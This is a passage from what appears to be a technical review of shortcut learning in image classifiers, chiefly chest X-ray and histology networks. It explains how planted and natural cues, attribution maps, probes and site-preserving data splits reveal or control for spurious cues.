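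Anyone choosing by the held-out test would pick DarkCovidNet, which ranked its own test images perfectly but did little better than guessing elsewhere. It scored low on dataset I, where a network that had learned to recognise the web collection should have done well, because the COVID-19 images came from that collection. DarkCovidNet may instead have learned to recognise the Stanford images and treated everything else as COVID-19.

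Four of the networks still scored between 0.76 and 0.91 with the lungs hidden, so they could distinguish the classes from parts of the image that should contain no sign of the disease. The test probably misses some shortcuts, because the box that hides the lungs might also cover a side marker, and the test cannot detect cues inside the lungs.

Haynes and colleagues conclude that pretraining on chest X-rays makes a network less likely to depend on shortcuts, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The network that had trained on pneumonia images scored just 0.629 on its own test, so it had learned little from the COVID-19 collection, including shortcuts. They measure stability by how little the AUC varies across the four datasets, so a network that guessed everywhere would get a perfect result. The Wehbe network did better, but its private COVID-19 images could account for the difference.

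Another comparison suggests that a confounded training set can still be useful. The Wehbe network scored between 0.58 and 0.64 on the three outside datasets before the extra training on the web and Stanford images, and between 0.77 and 0.83 afterwards. Although the collection's labels could be predicted from the source alone, the network apparently also learned something about the disease from it.

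### Other reasons for a fall

Given the hidden-lung test, DarkCovidNet probably failed because it relied on a shortcut. The fall in its score alone would have been much weaker evidence of this, because the task can also be harder at a new hospital for a model that looks only at signs of disease.

A model may score lower at another hospital because the patients there are less severely ill. If its AUC is 0.95 for severe cases and 0.70 for mild ones, its overall AUC is the average of the two, weighted by how common each is. The overall AUC is 0.90 at a hospital where 80% of the cases are severe and 0.75 where only 20% are, although the model's decision rule has not changed. Accuracy, unlike AUC, also depends on how common the disease is. A model that correctly identifies 90% of sick patients and 80% of healthy ones is right 85% of the time if half the patients are sick, but 80.5% of the time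 if 5% are.

Hospitals also label images differently. One may take its labels from radiologists' reports and another from laboratory tests. Mild COVID-19 may leave no visible sign on an X-ray, so some images with a positive laboratory test contain nothing for a model to find. If a fifth of the positive images show no sign, even a model that ranks the rest perfectly will have an AUC of only 0.90. Poor exposure or low resolution can also lower the AUC by hiding signs of disease.

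Testers can separate these effects from a shortcut by testing a second model, trained on images without the suspected cue, at the same new hospital. If both models lose about the same amount of accuracy, the cue is probably not the reason. Training images without the cue are easiest to get when the experimenters added the cue themselves.

### Planted cues in medical images

Boland and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in 2,914 CheXpert images. In separate experiments, they added faint noise, a small square in a fixed place, or a small square in a varying place, so that the cue predicted the label perfectly in training. They then tested the networks on a balanced set that still contained the cue, on CheXpert images without the cue, and on images without the cue from MIMIC, a collection from a different institution. The table gives the AUC after ordinary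 training.

| Cue in the training images | Balanced test | CheXpert, no cue | MIMIC, no cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 to 0.76, depending on the cue in the test | 0.754 | 0.737 |
| Noise | 0.489 | 0.491 | 0.461 |
| Square in a fixed place | 0.533 | 0.599 | 0.548 |
| Square in a varying place | 0.554 | 0.704 | 0.688 |

The last row shows how a test at another hospital can hide a shortcut. On MIMIC, the network trained with the varying square scored only 0.049 lower than the one trained without a cue, but on the balanced test the gap was 0.198.

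An i.i.d. test would have contained the square as reliably as the training images did, so the network would probably have scored close to 1.0. Without the square, it scored 0.704 at the same hospital and 0.016 lower at the other hospital. The network trained without the square lost almost the same amount, 0.017, between the two hospitals. Almost all of the first network's total fall would therefore come from the missing square rather than the change of hospital.

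The balanced test is more revealing because of the comparisons that make up an AUC. Each comparison pairs a diseased image with a healthy one. If each class has the cue in half its images, the cue favours the right answer in a quarter of the pairs, favours the wrong one in another quarter, and is the same for both images in the rest. Let *g*, *m* and *s* be the probability of ranking a pair correctly in these three cases. Then

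AUC = ¼*g* + ¼*m* + ½*s*.

A network that always follows the cue when it can has *g* = 1 and *m* = 0. If it has also learned enough about the disease to reach *s* = 0.70, it scores 0.60 on the balanced test. At a hospital where no image has the cue, every pair is of the third type, so the same network scores 0.70.

The network relied less on the cue when the cue matched the label less often in training. Boland and colleagues compared the share of diseased images that the network detected when the cue agreed with the label and when it conflicted with it. For the varying square, the gap was 99 percentage points when the cue always matched the label in training, 79 when it matched 95% of the time and 20 when it matched 75% of the time.

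The same experiments on photographs of skin lesions used a second collection as the outside test. The score of the network trained without a planted cue fell from 0.811 to 0.677 on the outside test. A natural shortcut, a different mix of conditions or different image quality could explain the drop, and the comparison doesn't show which. The outside test had only 138 images, so each score on it has a standard error of roughly 0.05.

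Boland and colleagues propose a remedy that uses two networks. The teacher trains on a fifth of the images, none of which contain the cue. The student then trains on the remaining images, which contain the cue, and learns to match both the labels and the teacher's predictions at several layers. With the varying square, the student scored between 0.761 and 0.763 on all three tests. The method doesn't need a record of which images in the large set contain the cue, but somebody still has to assemble a smaller set without it.

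Müller and Berens used a cue that was already in the images, the patient's sex. The task was to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) in CheXpert images, and they selected the training images so that sex predicted the diagnosis 95% of the time. In another experiment, the task was to find drusen, small deposits under the retina, in eye scans. The cue there was a filter that removed a narrow band of fine detail from some scans.

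They tested each network on the original test images, a balanced selection, and a reversed selection in which the usual relation between cue and diagnosis held for only 5% of images. None of the original eye scans had the filter. The table compares ordinary training with three of the remedies they tried.

| Training method | Effusion: original | Effusion: balanced | Effusion: reversed | Drusen: original | Drusen: balanced | Drusen: reversed |
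|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Disentanglement | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Both | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The ordinary network's score of 0.99 on the original eye scans does not reveal a shortcut. A test at a new hospital where the cue is absent might not reveal one either. For effusion, even the score on the balanced test looks respectable, and only the reversed test shows that the network relied heavily on sex.

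The formula above shows how both can be true. In the reversed test, sex favours the wrong answer in about 90% of the pairs, so the score depends mostly on *m*. If the classes and sexes are about equal in number, scores of 0.79 and 0.46 imply that *s* is at least 0.87 and *m* is about 0.42. The ordinary network was therefore good at ranking two patients of the same sex, which shows that it had learned to recognise effusion. But it gave sex too much weight, so it got most pairs wrong when sex favoured the wrong answer.

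*Rebalancing* means repeating the rare training images, here those that conflict with the cue, until the cue no longer predicts the label. *Disentanglement* splits the network's internal representation of an image into one part for the disease, *z*₁, and one for the cue, *z*₂. The version in the table adds a penalty *D* for any statistical dependence between them, so that training minimises

classification loss + λ*D*(*z*₁, *z*₂),

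where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Müller and Berens recommend combining the two, which clearly helped with the eye scans. For effusion, the combination did not beat rebalancing alone by more than the variation between training runs, though it removed more information about sex. A simple classifier could predict sex from the disease part of the representation with 85% accuracy after ordinary training, 67% after rebalancing and 54% after both, where guessing gives about 50%. Rebalancing alone scored almost the same as the combination on the reversed test, so the information about sex that it left behind did little harm.

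Both methods require a label for the cue in every training image. They also address only one cue at a time here, while the collections that DeGrave and colleagues studied had several cues, and a model could use one in place of another.

### When the new hospital has the same cue

Doctors treat many collapsed lungs by inserting a chest drain, a tube that is clearly visible on an X-ray. Public collections contain many images taken after treatment, so the drain predicts the diagnosis. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports that performance fell on both CheXpert and NIH-CXR14, a collection from a different institution, when the test left out images with drains. Leaving out those images may also have changed the severity of the remaining cases, so the drains may not explain the whole fall.

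Since hospitals everywhere use drains, a network that relies on them to detect pneumothorax could score equally well at many hospitals. For example, if 60% of the pneumothorax images at each hospital show a drain, and the network detects all of these cases but only 40% of those without a drain, it will detect 76% of cases at every hospital. It will still miss 60% of untreated patients, for whom a diagnosis matters most.

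*Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces* (2022) points out that a link between an X-ray's watermark and a diagnosis does not hold at a hospital that uses other watermarks or none. Testing at another hospital is therefore useful for finding cues that come from local habits, but poorly suited to finding cues that come from medical practice in general. The same limit applies to preserved-site cross-validation, which keeps all of a hospital's images on one side of the split.

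A vision-language model may also get a stable score across hospitals by making little use of the X-ray. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) covered or swapped the images in such tests and found that text-only models could match the accuracy of models that also received the X-ray, though only models that used the image reached the level of radiologists. A model that answers from how common each named finding usually is will score about the same at another hospital, as long as the questions and frequencies stay similar.

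### Written radiology reports

Models that write a whole report are harder to compare between hospitals, because radiologists describe the same findings in different ways. *Reporting Practice Matters* (2026) examined nine models on four collections of chest X-rays. It showed that a model's report can score differently against two reference reports that have identical clinical findings but differ in structure, detail or terminology. A model may therefore score lower at a new hospital only because the radiologists there write reports differently.

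A score for wording can also stay nearly the same while the clinical content gets worse. *Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation* (2026) tested a report-writing model with BLEU-4, which measures overlap in short sequences of words, and with a clinical F1 score, which is 1 when the report has all the right findings and no wrong ones. BLEU-4 was 0.118 on MIMIC and 0.110 on another collection, IU X-ray, but F1 fell from 0.483 to 0.202.

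On 22 examinations from outside both collections, F1 fell to 0.071. The sample is too small to estimate the drop precisely, but the errors suggest one cause. Physicians found unsupported comparisons over time in nine of the model's reports and 20 of the baseline model's. Radiologists routinely write phrases such as "unchanged since the last examination", so both models may have learned to produce them whether or not the images support them.

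In *SHOVIR*, Ruffini, Salmé and colleagues (2026) look for shortcuts without going to a new hospital. They hide parts of X-rays from MIMIC and from PadChest-GR, another collection that records where each finding appears. If a model still reports a finding after its visible evidence is hidden, they call this a direct shortcut. If hiding another disease in the image makes the model stop reporting a finding that is still visible, they call this a contextual shortcut. Shortcut behaviour varied widely across eight models and between the two collections. The models that wrote the best reports on unaltered images were not always those that relied most on the right part of the image.

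Contextual shortcuts are harder to judge than direct ones. *RoentMod* (2025) used a generative model to add a single disease to X-rays that showed no disease, and found that every model it tested changed its predictions for other diseases too. For instance, adding fluid in the lungs changed the predicted probability of a hernia. Some diseases occur together, so a radiologist who saw one might reasonably think another more likely. Testers need to know how often the diseases really occur together before they can tell a shortcut from a sensible use of context.

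## Finding out which cue a trained model uses

To find out whether a model relies on a cue, testers have to experiment on that model or on others trained like it. The RoentMod experiments, for example, changed one thing in an X-ray to see how that affected a model's answers. A cue-only baseline can't replace such an experiment, because it doesn't involve the model under test.

### Changing the cue in the image

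Testers can add, remove or swap a cue without changing the rest of the image, then compare the model's answers before and after. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) turned this comparison into a score. They trained networks to sort X-rays of hands into age groups, and in some training sets they pasted a hospital's tag onto the images of children who had not reached puberty. The score is the probability that the model answers "pre-puberty" with the tag, given that it answered something else without it.

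Suppose a network assigns 100 of 500 untagged images to the pre-puberty group. The testers add the tag to the other 400, and the network now assigns 360 of them to that group, so the score is 360/400, or 0.9. The first 100 images don't count because the network had already assigned them to the pre-puberty group. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that a network relied on the cue if it scored above 0.85, and treated a network as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every class and every cue they tried.

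A useful control is to test the same edit on a network trained without the tag. If that network also changes many of its answers, the edit must be disturbing something besides the cue. For example, adding a tag covers whatever was underneath it, and covering a cue with a dark rectangle adds new edges.

For a property such as texture, a clean edit may be impossible. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) applied several edits to 800 ImageNet photographs and measured how much texture and shape remained. It measured texture by fine detail, and shape by how well the edges matched those of the original.

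| Edit | Texture remaining | Shape remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges | 52% | 80% |
| Gaussian blur | 35% | 66% |
| Box blur | 19% | 36% |
| Cutting the image into a 6 × 6 grid and shuffling the pieces | 100% | 18% |

Stronger blurs remove more of both texture and shape, so a fall in accuracy after a strong blur could come from the loss of either. Shuffling pieces of an image leaves straight edges between them, which may lower a network's accuracy for reasons unrelated to shape. Some networks have also trained on images with similar distortions and may be more accurate on the edited images for that reason alone.

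Generative models can make more natural-looking edits, for example by painting plausible lung tissue where a chest drain used to be. But these models have learned which things tend to occur together, so removing a drain might also remove signs of the collapsed lung. A classifier's answer could then change even if the classifier ignored drains. The interpretation of the RoentMod results also depends on the edits changing only what was intended. If adding fluid to the lungs also altered other parts of the X-ray, those alterations could explain why the predicted probability of a hernia changed. A generator that redraws the whole picture will also alter the faint camera and compression traces that Stojnić and colleagues studied.

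One check is to have the generator redraw the same area and keep the cue. Suppose 30% of a model's answers change when the generator removes the drain, and 22% change when it redraws the area with the drain still there. Removing the drain then accounts for about 8 of the 30 percentage points.

These edits all require testers to decide what to change. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*, describe a search that doesn't. It divides an image into regions and looks for a set *S* whose removal would turn the right answer, say "goose", into a competing one such as "coot". If *p* is the model's confidence in an answer, a version of their score with equal weights is

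[*p*(coot without *S*) + 1 − *p*(goose without *S*)] + [1 − *p*(coot from *S* alone) + *p*(goose from *S* alone)].

For example, removing the goose's neck might leave a confidence of 0.6 in "coot" and 0.3 in "goose", while the neck alone gives 0.1 and 0.7. The score is then 1.3 + 1.6 = 2.9 out of a possible 4. At each step, the search adds the region that raises the score most, and it stops when the answer changes or it reaches a step limit.

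The search finds a region that the model's answer depends on, but that region need not be a shortcut. A goose's neck is a valid cue for the label "goose", while a patch of water would suggest a shortcut. Chen and colleagues warn that masking regions can produce unnatural images. They fill the gaps with blurred or averaged versions of the original, which makes the edit less abrupt but doesn't guarantee that the model processes the result like an ordinary photograph.

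### Images with conflicting cues

Testers can make two cues point to different answers, rather than removing one, and see which the model follows. The best-known test of this kind is in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018). They used style transfer, a technique that redraws one picture with the surface appearance of another, to give objects the texture of a different class. When they combined the shape of a cat with the skin of an elephant, a ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%. Its next two answers were "indri", a kind of lemur, at 26.4% and "black swan" at 9.6%.

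The full test has 1,280 images from 16 categories. If a network names the shape's category in *n*ₛ images and the texture's category in *n*ₜ, its shape bias is

*n*ₛ / (*n*ₛ + *n*ₜ).

A network whose answer matches the shape in 200 images and the texture in 600 has a shape bias of 25%. The calculation leaves out the other 480 images, where the answer matches neither. Convolutional networks trained on ImageNet mostly followed texture, while people mostly followed shape. For several years, this difference was the standard evidence that such networks recognise objects by their texture.

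Burgert and colleagues found three faults in the test. The transferred textures also contained colours and pieces of outline from the texture's category. Texture covered the background as well as the object, so it took up more of the picture than the shape did. Human participants answered by clicking icons that showed each category's silhouette, which may have encouraged them to go by shape.

They also argue that the cue a network follows when cues conflict may not be the one its accuracy depends on in ordinary photographs. To measure that dependence, they weakened one image property at a time and recorded how much accuracy remained. Twenty people did the same task, seeing each picture for a fifth of a second. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the unedited photographs.

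| | 3 × 3 shuffle (overall shape) | 6 × 6 shuffle (local shape) | Bilateral filter (texture) | Greyscale (colour) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture. Disrupting local shape caused a large drop, to 27.6%, but the edits were not equally strong. By their measurements, the bilateral filter leaves about half of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle leaves less than a fifth of the shape. The experiment is good evidence that a ResNet-50 can usually classify images correctly with much less texture, but weaker evidence that it relies more on shape than on texture.

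The result also depends on what the images show. Networks that Burgert and colleagues trained on satellite and aerial photographs lost much more accuracy when texture was reduced, probably because fields and residential areas differ mainly in their surface patterns. Many networks trained on medical images depended heavily on colour.

*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, March 2026) argues that stylised images give unstable estimates. People often could not recognise the cues. Agreement between participants was 0.73 for the shapes but only 0.29 for the textures, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

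The list of allowed answers also affects the measured shape bias. An ImageNet network chooses among 1,000 classes, but the test considers only a few. If a network's top three answers are "rabbit", "cat" and "dog", and "rabbit" is not on the list, the test records "cat". Kim and colleagues found that, on average, convolutional networks named the shape in 4% of the images and the texture in 21% when all the classes counted, compared with 20% and 30% with the restricted list. These averages give a shape bias of 16% with the full list and 40% with the restricted one, although the networks and images are the same.

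A ratio can also hide how well a network recognises either cue. A network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right has the same shape bias, 80%, as one that gets 80% and 20% right. When Kim and colleagues stored networks' numbers with less and less precision, shape bias rose on the original test even though ImageNet accuracy fell. On Kim and colleagues' own test, the networks got worse at recognising both shape and texture.

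That test, called REFINED-BIAS, contains 6,000 images from 20 categories, half chosen for their distinctive shapes and half for their textures. It shows the network each cue separately and records where the network ranks the right answer among all the classes. *Sensitivity* to a cue is the average of 1/rank, so a network that ranks the right answer first, second and fourth in three images scores (1 + ½ + ¼) / 3 = 0.58. Texture preference is texture sensitivity divided by the sum of the two sensitivities. A ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the original test.

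However, REFINED-BIAS shows the cues separately, so it measures what a network can recognise from each cue, not which cue it would follow if both were present. The 0.49 also depends on whether the ten shape categories are as easy to recognise as the ten texture categories. Kim and colleagues validated the test partly by checking that different training methods produced the results they expected, which is weak support if those expectations are wrong. Reporting the two sensitivities separately is still a clear improvement on reporting a single ratio.

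### Attribution maps

Testers usually look at attribution maps for a few images and check whether the maps highlight something that should not matter, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the side markers on chest X-rays. Testers don't need to edit the images or have a cue in mind in advance, but it is hard to know whether a highlighted area influenced the model's answer.

Adebayo and colleagues tested this on networks whose cues they had planted, either the hospital tag, a pattern of stripes, or a blurred background. They compared each map for a tagged image with an ideal map that marked only the tag. The similarity index they used is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. The table shows the results for gradient maps, which measure how much a slight change to each pixel would change the network's answer.

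| Images | Network that relies on the tag | Network that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Dog photographs | 0.71 | 0.76 |

The maps highlighted the tag almost as much when the network ignored it as when the network used it. On the dog photographs, they highlighted it slightly more when the network ignored it. Someone looking at the maps could easily have concluded that the network relied on the tag when it did not. When the cue was a blurred background, none of the mapping methods reliably showed that the network used it.

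A tester who doesn't suspect the tag may have only untagged images to look at. On untagged hand X-rays, the gradient maps of the tag-reliant network and the normal one had a similarity of 0.37. Adebayo and colleagues regard scores from 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, so the maps did differ. But the difference would help only a tester who had a normal network for comparison, and it would not identify the tag as the cue.

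They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to judge networks that classify dog breeds. Participants rated how willing they were to recommend each network, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Those who had not been warned about possible cues gave the cue-reliant networks a median rating of 4 without explanations and 3 with attribution maps, so the maps made them more cautious but not enough to reject the networks. Participants who had been warned also gave a median rating of 3 with attribution maps. Their median fell to 2 only with TCAV, a method that measures how strongly an answer depends on a concept the tester defined in advance. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) responds to this work by arguing that some explanation methods may be able to reveal unknown cues.

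OSCAR, a method from December 2025, replaces visual inspection with a comparison of three networks. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, tested it on face photographs, chest X-rays and brain scans. To check whether a network that recognises blond hair is using gender as a cue, the procedure is:

1. Train a second network to predict gender, and a third to recognise blond hair from images in which hair colour and gender are roughly unrelated.
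2. Make attribution maps for all three networks on the same test images, and divide each map into regions.
3. Rank the regions of each map by importance, then take each region's median rank across all the images. This gives one ranking per network.
4. Calculate how closely the tested network's ranking follows the gender network's, after removing what the third network's ranking can explain.

The last step uses a *partial correlation*. Let *r*ₜₐ be the correlation between the tested network and the attribute (gender) network, *r*ₜ₀ the correlation between the tested network and the balanced one, and *r*ₐ₀ the correlation between the attribute network and the balanced one. Then

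partial correlation = (*r*ₜₐ − *r*ₜ₀*r*ₐ₀) / √((1 − *r*ₜ₀²)(1 − *r*ₐ₀²)).

The correction matters because networks trained on faces may all give high ranks to the same regions. If *r*ₜₐ is 0.6, *r*ₜ₀ is 0.8 and *r*ₐ₀ is 0.75, the numerator is 0.6 − (0.8 × 0.75) = 0, and the apparent similarity between the tested network and the gender network disappears. If *r*ₜ₀ is instead 0.5 and *r*ₐ₀ is 0.3, the partial correlation is (0.6 − 0.15) / 0.83 = 0.54, so most of the similarity remains.

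Achara and colleagues trained the tested network on 10,000 faces that included only 25 blond men and 25 women who were not blond, so gender agreed with hair colour 99.5% of the time. The partial correlation was 0.96 for a ResNet-50 trained on these faces and about 0.90 for a network that detected fluid around the lungs in X-rays, where the patient's sex was an equally reliable cue. As they added conflicting images to the training set, the correlation became negative for faces and moved towards zero for X-rays.

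Reducing the influence of the regions that OSCAR had linked to gender raised the ResNet-50's accuracy from 20.8% to 74.8% on the group of faces it handled worst, whereas shuffled versions of the same map left accuracy at about 21% on average. This is stronger evidence than the correlation because it shows that those regions affected the answers. On chest X-rays, the improvement was small for one network and absent for another.

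Including the balanced network partly addresses the objection from Adebayo and colleagues. If maps highlight a tag whether or not a network uses it, the balanced network's map should highlight it too, and the partial correlation will discount it. But OSCAR depends on the quality of the maps, and it requires aligned images, so that a region shows roughly the same part of the face or body in each one. It may also work less well when the cue and the intended feature occupy the same region.

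### Reading internal representations

Testers can also train a probe to predict a cue from the network's intermediate activations. If the probe succeeds, the network has encoded the cue but may not use it to reach its answer.

A probe can detect information that a network doesn't use. Suppose a network represents an X-ray by two numbers, *z*₁, which measures signs of disease, and *z*₂, which records the patient's sex, and calculates its answer as 3*z*₁ + 0*z*₂. A probe can recover the patient's sex perfectly from *z*₂, but changing *z*₂ has no effect on the answer.

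Achara and colleagues also found that a probe's scores barely differed between a biased and a balanced chest X-ray network. The probe predicted sex with an AUC of 0.924 from the biased network and 0.909 from the balanced one, although the biased network did much worse on the patients for whom sex was misleading. Removing the direction that encoded the attribute did not change the performance of their biased networks, so even deleting what a probe finds may fail to expose a shortcut.

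Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, address this by varying how strongly a network encodes the cue. Their main example is age in networks that detect fluid around the lungs. Each network has shared layers followed by two outputs, one for the disease and one for age. Training adjusts the shared layers to reduce

disease loss + γ × age loss.

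The shared layers encode age more strongly when γ is positive and less strongly when it is negative. The researchers trained 125 networks, with five random seeds for each of 25 values of γ. They measured encoding by how accurately a probe could predict age, and unfairness by how much the rates of correct and false detections changed with age. If unfairness rises consistently with encoding, they conclude that the network uses age as a shortcut.

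The test was repeated on training sets with different age gaps between patients with and without the condition. A negative correlation in the table means that networks with larger errors in predicting age, which indicate weaker encoding of age, were fairer.

| Training set | Difference in average age | Correlation between age error and unfairness | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, balanced by age | Close to zero | 0.116 | 0.218 |
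| Chest X-rays, original | 3.1 years | −0.224 | 0.016 |
| Chest X-rays, biased by age | 11.2 years | −0.668 | Below 0.001 |
| Skin photographs, acne | 18.6 years | −0.177 | 0.075 |

Knowing only that a network encoded age would have been a poor guide to whether it used age as a cue. Among networks whose probes predicted age to within about nine years, error rates changed by 1.6% per decade of age in those trained on balanced data and by 47% in those trained on biased data.

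Brown, Tomasev and colleagues found no shortcut in the acne network, although it encoded age strongly and missed more cases in older patients. It may have missed them because acne looks different in older people, or because the training set contains too few older patients. But the correlation for acne is only slightly weaker than the one they accept as evidence of a shortcut in the original X-rays, and its *p*-value of 0.075 doesn't show that the effect is absent.

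The test shows whether a training procedure produces a shortcut, but not how much a given network depends on it. It needs a record of the attribute for each patient, and varying γ has to change the encoding of the attribute over a wide range. It detects only shortcuts that make accuracy unequal between groups.

Researchers can also compare representations between networks. They show each network the same images and make a table of how similar its responses to the two images in each pair are. If two networks' tables match, the researchers infer that the networks represent the images in similar ways. Sundaram and colleagues compared their networks with idealised symmetry detectors in this way.

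*Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) shows that the tables can differ between networks that do the same job equally well. This happens when the set of images has a symmetry, for example when it contains one picture rotated to every angle. The object in the picture need not be symmetric.

In their simplest example, four artificial neurons respond to a direction θ. Their preferred directions are 90° apart, starting from an arbitrary offset φ, and each neuron's response is the cosine of the angle between θ and its preferred direction, or zero if the cosine is negative. For two directions 90° apart that match preferred directions when φ is zero, the similarity of the responses is

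sin φ × cos φ.

This is 0 when φ is 0° and 0.5 when φ is 45°. Subtracting the responses of opposite neurons recovers the direction exactly in both cases, so the offset doesn't change what the network can do.

The effect also appeared in networks trained to reproduce 180 rotated copies of a handwritten Japanese character. The similarity between two networks fell as the difference between their offsets grew (a correlation of −0.91), but the offset was not clearly related to how well they reproduced the images. A low similarity score therefore doesn't prove that two networks use different cues. The effect shrinks when many neurons with broad, overlapping responses cover the range of angles. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth found that similarity scores also varied with rotation in three standard pretrained networks, but they did not show that the differences were irrelevant to what those networks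 do.

If a cue and the intended feature always vary together in the test images, a network that represents only the cue can produce the same table of results as one that represents only the intended feature, so the two networks can be mistaken for each other.

### Named and unsuspected cues

Most of these methods, including editing a cue and setting it against another, require testers to name the cue first. Probes, OSCAR and shortcut testing also require its value for each image. But testers don't have to specify where the cue is to use OSCAR, so it can locate information about a patient's sex that people can't see in a scan.

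Attribution maps and the search by Chen and colleagues can point to an unsuspected cue, but a person still has to work out what the highlighted region contains and whether it should matter. Both methods work best for cues confined to one part of the image. A blurred background or a compression setting affects much of the image, so no single region identifies it. Accuracy maps like those of Cooper and colleagues can also reveal an unexpected pattern of failures across orientations without identifying its cause.

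Testers can then edit images to check whether the model relies on a suspicious region. For example, if the maps keep highlighting a marker in the corner of an X-ray, testers can paste that marker onto other X-rays and count how many of the model's answers change.

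## Building test splits that control for confounds

If pasting a marker onto other X-rays changes many of a model's answers, the marker should not predict the diagnosis in the next test. Testers control this mainly through the *split*, the rule for assigning images to training or the test.

### Splitting by patient, object or site

A random split of images often puts pictures of the same patient in both the training and test sets. Suppose a hospital has three X-rays of every patient and puts a random fifth of all the X-rays in the test set. The chance that a test image's two companion X-rays are also in the test set is about 0.2², or 4%. The other 96% of test images have at least one X-ray of the same patient in the training set, so a network could get them right by recognising the patient's ribs or pacemaker. Testers can remove this cue by keeping all images of a patient, or all photographs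 of an object, in the same set. But this doesn't remove cues that many patients share, such as the hospital's scanner.

*The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy* (Howard, Dolezal and colleagues, 2021) measured the effect of such shared cues in microscope slides of tumours from The Cancer Genome Atlas, an archive to which many hospitals contributed. Laboratories preserve, stain and scan tissue differently, which leaves a signature in the image. A network could identify the contributing site with an average AUC of 0.964 to 0.998, depending on the type of cancer. Standardising the colours reduced the AUC only modestly. The sites also treated different kinds of patients, so the signature could help a network predict a patient's ancestry or survival.

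In *cross-validation*, testers divide the data into *k* parts, called folds, and hold out each in turn, as in the Test-Set Stress-Test. Howard and colleagues propose *preserved-site cross-validation*, which keeps all of a site's patients in one fold. If testers assigned sites to folds at random, one fold might contain hardly any patients with the mutation they wanted to predict, so Howard and colleagues treat the assignment as an optimisation problem.

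Let *m*(*s*, *c*) be 1 if site *s* is in fold *c* and 0 otherwise, and let *n*(*s*, *f*) be the number of patients from site *s* in category *f*, such as "has the mutation". The best assignment minimises

Σ over *f* and *c* of [ Σₛ *m*(*s*, *c*) *n*(*s*, *f*) − (1/*k*) Σₛ *n*(*s*, *f*) ]²

while every site belongs to exactly one fold:

Σ over *c* of *m*(*s*, *c*) = 1 for every *s*.

The first term in the square brackets is the number of category *f* patients in the fold, and the second is the number it would have if those patients were divided equally among all folds.

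For example, a dataset might come from four sites with 40 patients each. Site A has 30 patients with the mutation, B has 10, and C and D have 20 each. With two folds, the target for each is 40 patients with the mutation and 40 without. Putting A with B and C with D meets the target, so the error is 0. Putting A with C gives one fold 50 patients with the mutation and 30 without, and the other fold the reverse. All four counts are off by 10, so the error is 4 × 10² = 400.

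Howard and colleagues compared ordinary cross-validation with preserved-site cross-validation, which keeps each site whole, on 58 features, including mutations, tumour stage and survival. The AUC was 0.069 lower on average with preserved sites. Networks could predict 56 of the features under ordinary cross-validation, but could no longer detect 20 of these with preserved sites. The table gives some of the larger falls.

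| Feature | AUC, ordinary cross-validation | AUC, preserved-site cross-validation |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestry, breast cancer | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| Ancestry, colorectal cancer | 0.883 | 0.795 |
| RHOA mutation, head and neck cancer | 0.733 | 0.470 |
| ALK gene fusion, lung adenocarcinoma | 0.637 | 0.417 |

Performance dropped much less for features with a visible basis in the tissue. The networks predicted tumour grade in head and neck cancer, and HER2 status in breast cancer, equally well under both methods. The 0.417 for ALK fusions is below the 0.5 expected from guessing. This could be noise, since some of the genetic changes are rare, or the signature may have been associated with the wrong answer at the new sites.

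The optimisation cannot always balance the folds. It balanced them perfectly for 32 of the 58 features, but for seven, all in colorectal cancer, at least one count was off by more than ten patients. For one of those seven, a single site supplied most of the patients with a known result, so one fold contained over three quarters of those patients.

Splitting by site prevents the signatures of the training sites from raising the test score, but a network can still learn them. Howard and colleagues warn that such a split can also hide a real link between tissue and outcome if the link exists at only one site. Cues that all the sites share, such as chest drains in X-rays of collapsed lungs, remain in the test.

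### Matching and counterbalancing

Testers who know the cue can choose test images so that it no longer predicts the answer. In *matching*, they pair each image from one class with an image from the other that has the same value of the cue. Suppose a collection has one image each from 1,000 sick patients, 900 of them over 60, and 1,000 healthy ones, 300 of them over 60. Calling everyone over 60 sick would be right 80% of the time. Matching by age group gives 300 pairs of older patients and 100 pairs of younger ones, and the same rule is then right half the time. But this discards 1,200 of the 2,000 images, and also matching for sex and scanner would discard more.

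*Counterbalancing* means including every combination of cue and class equally often. VQA v2, a large collection of questions about photographs, does something similar by pairing each question with two images that have different answers. As a result, "yes" and "no" are about equally likely overall, and knowing only the question should be less useful.

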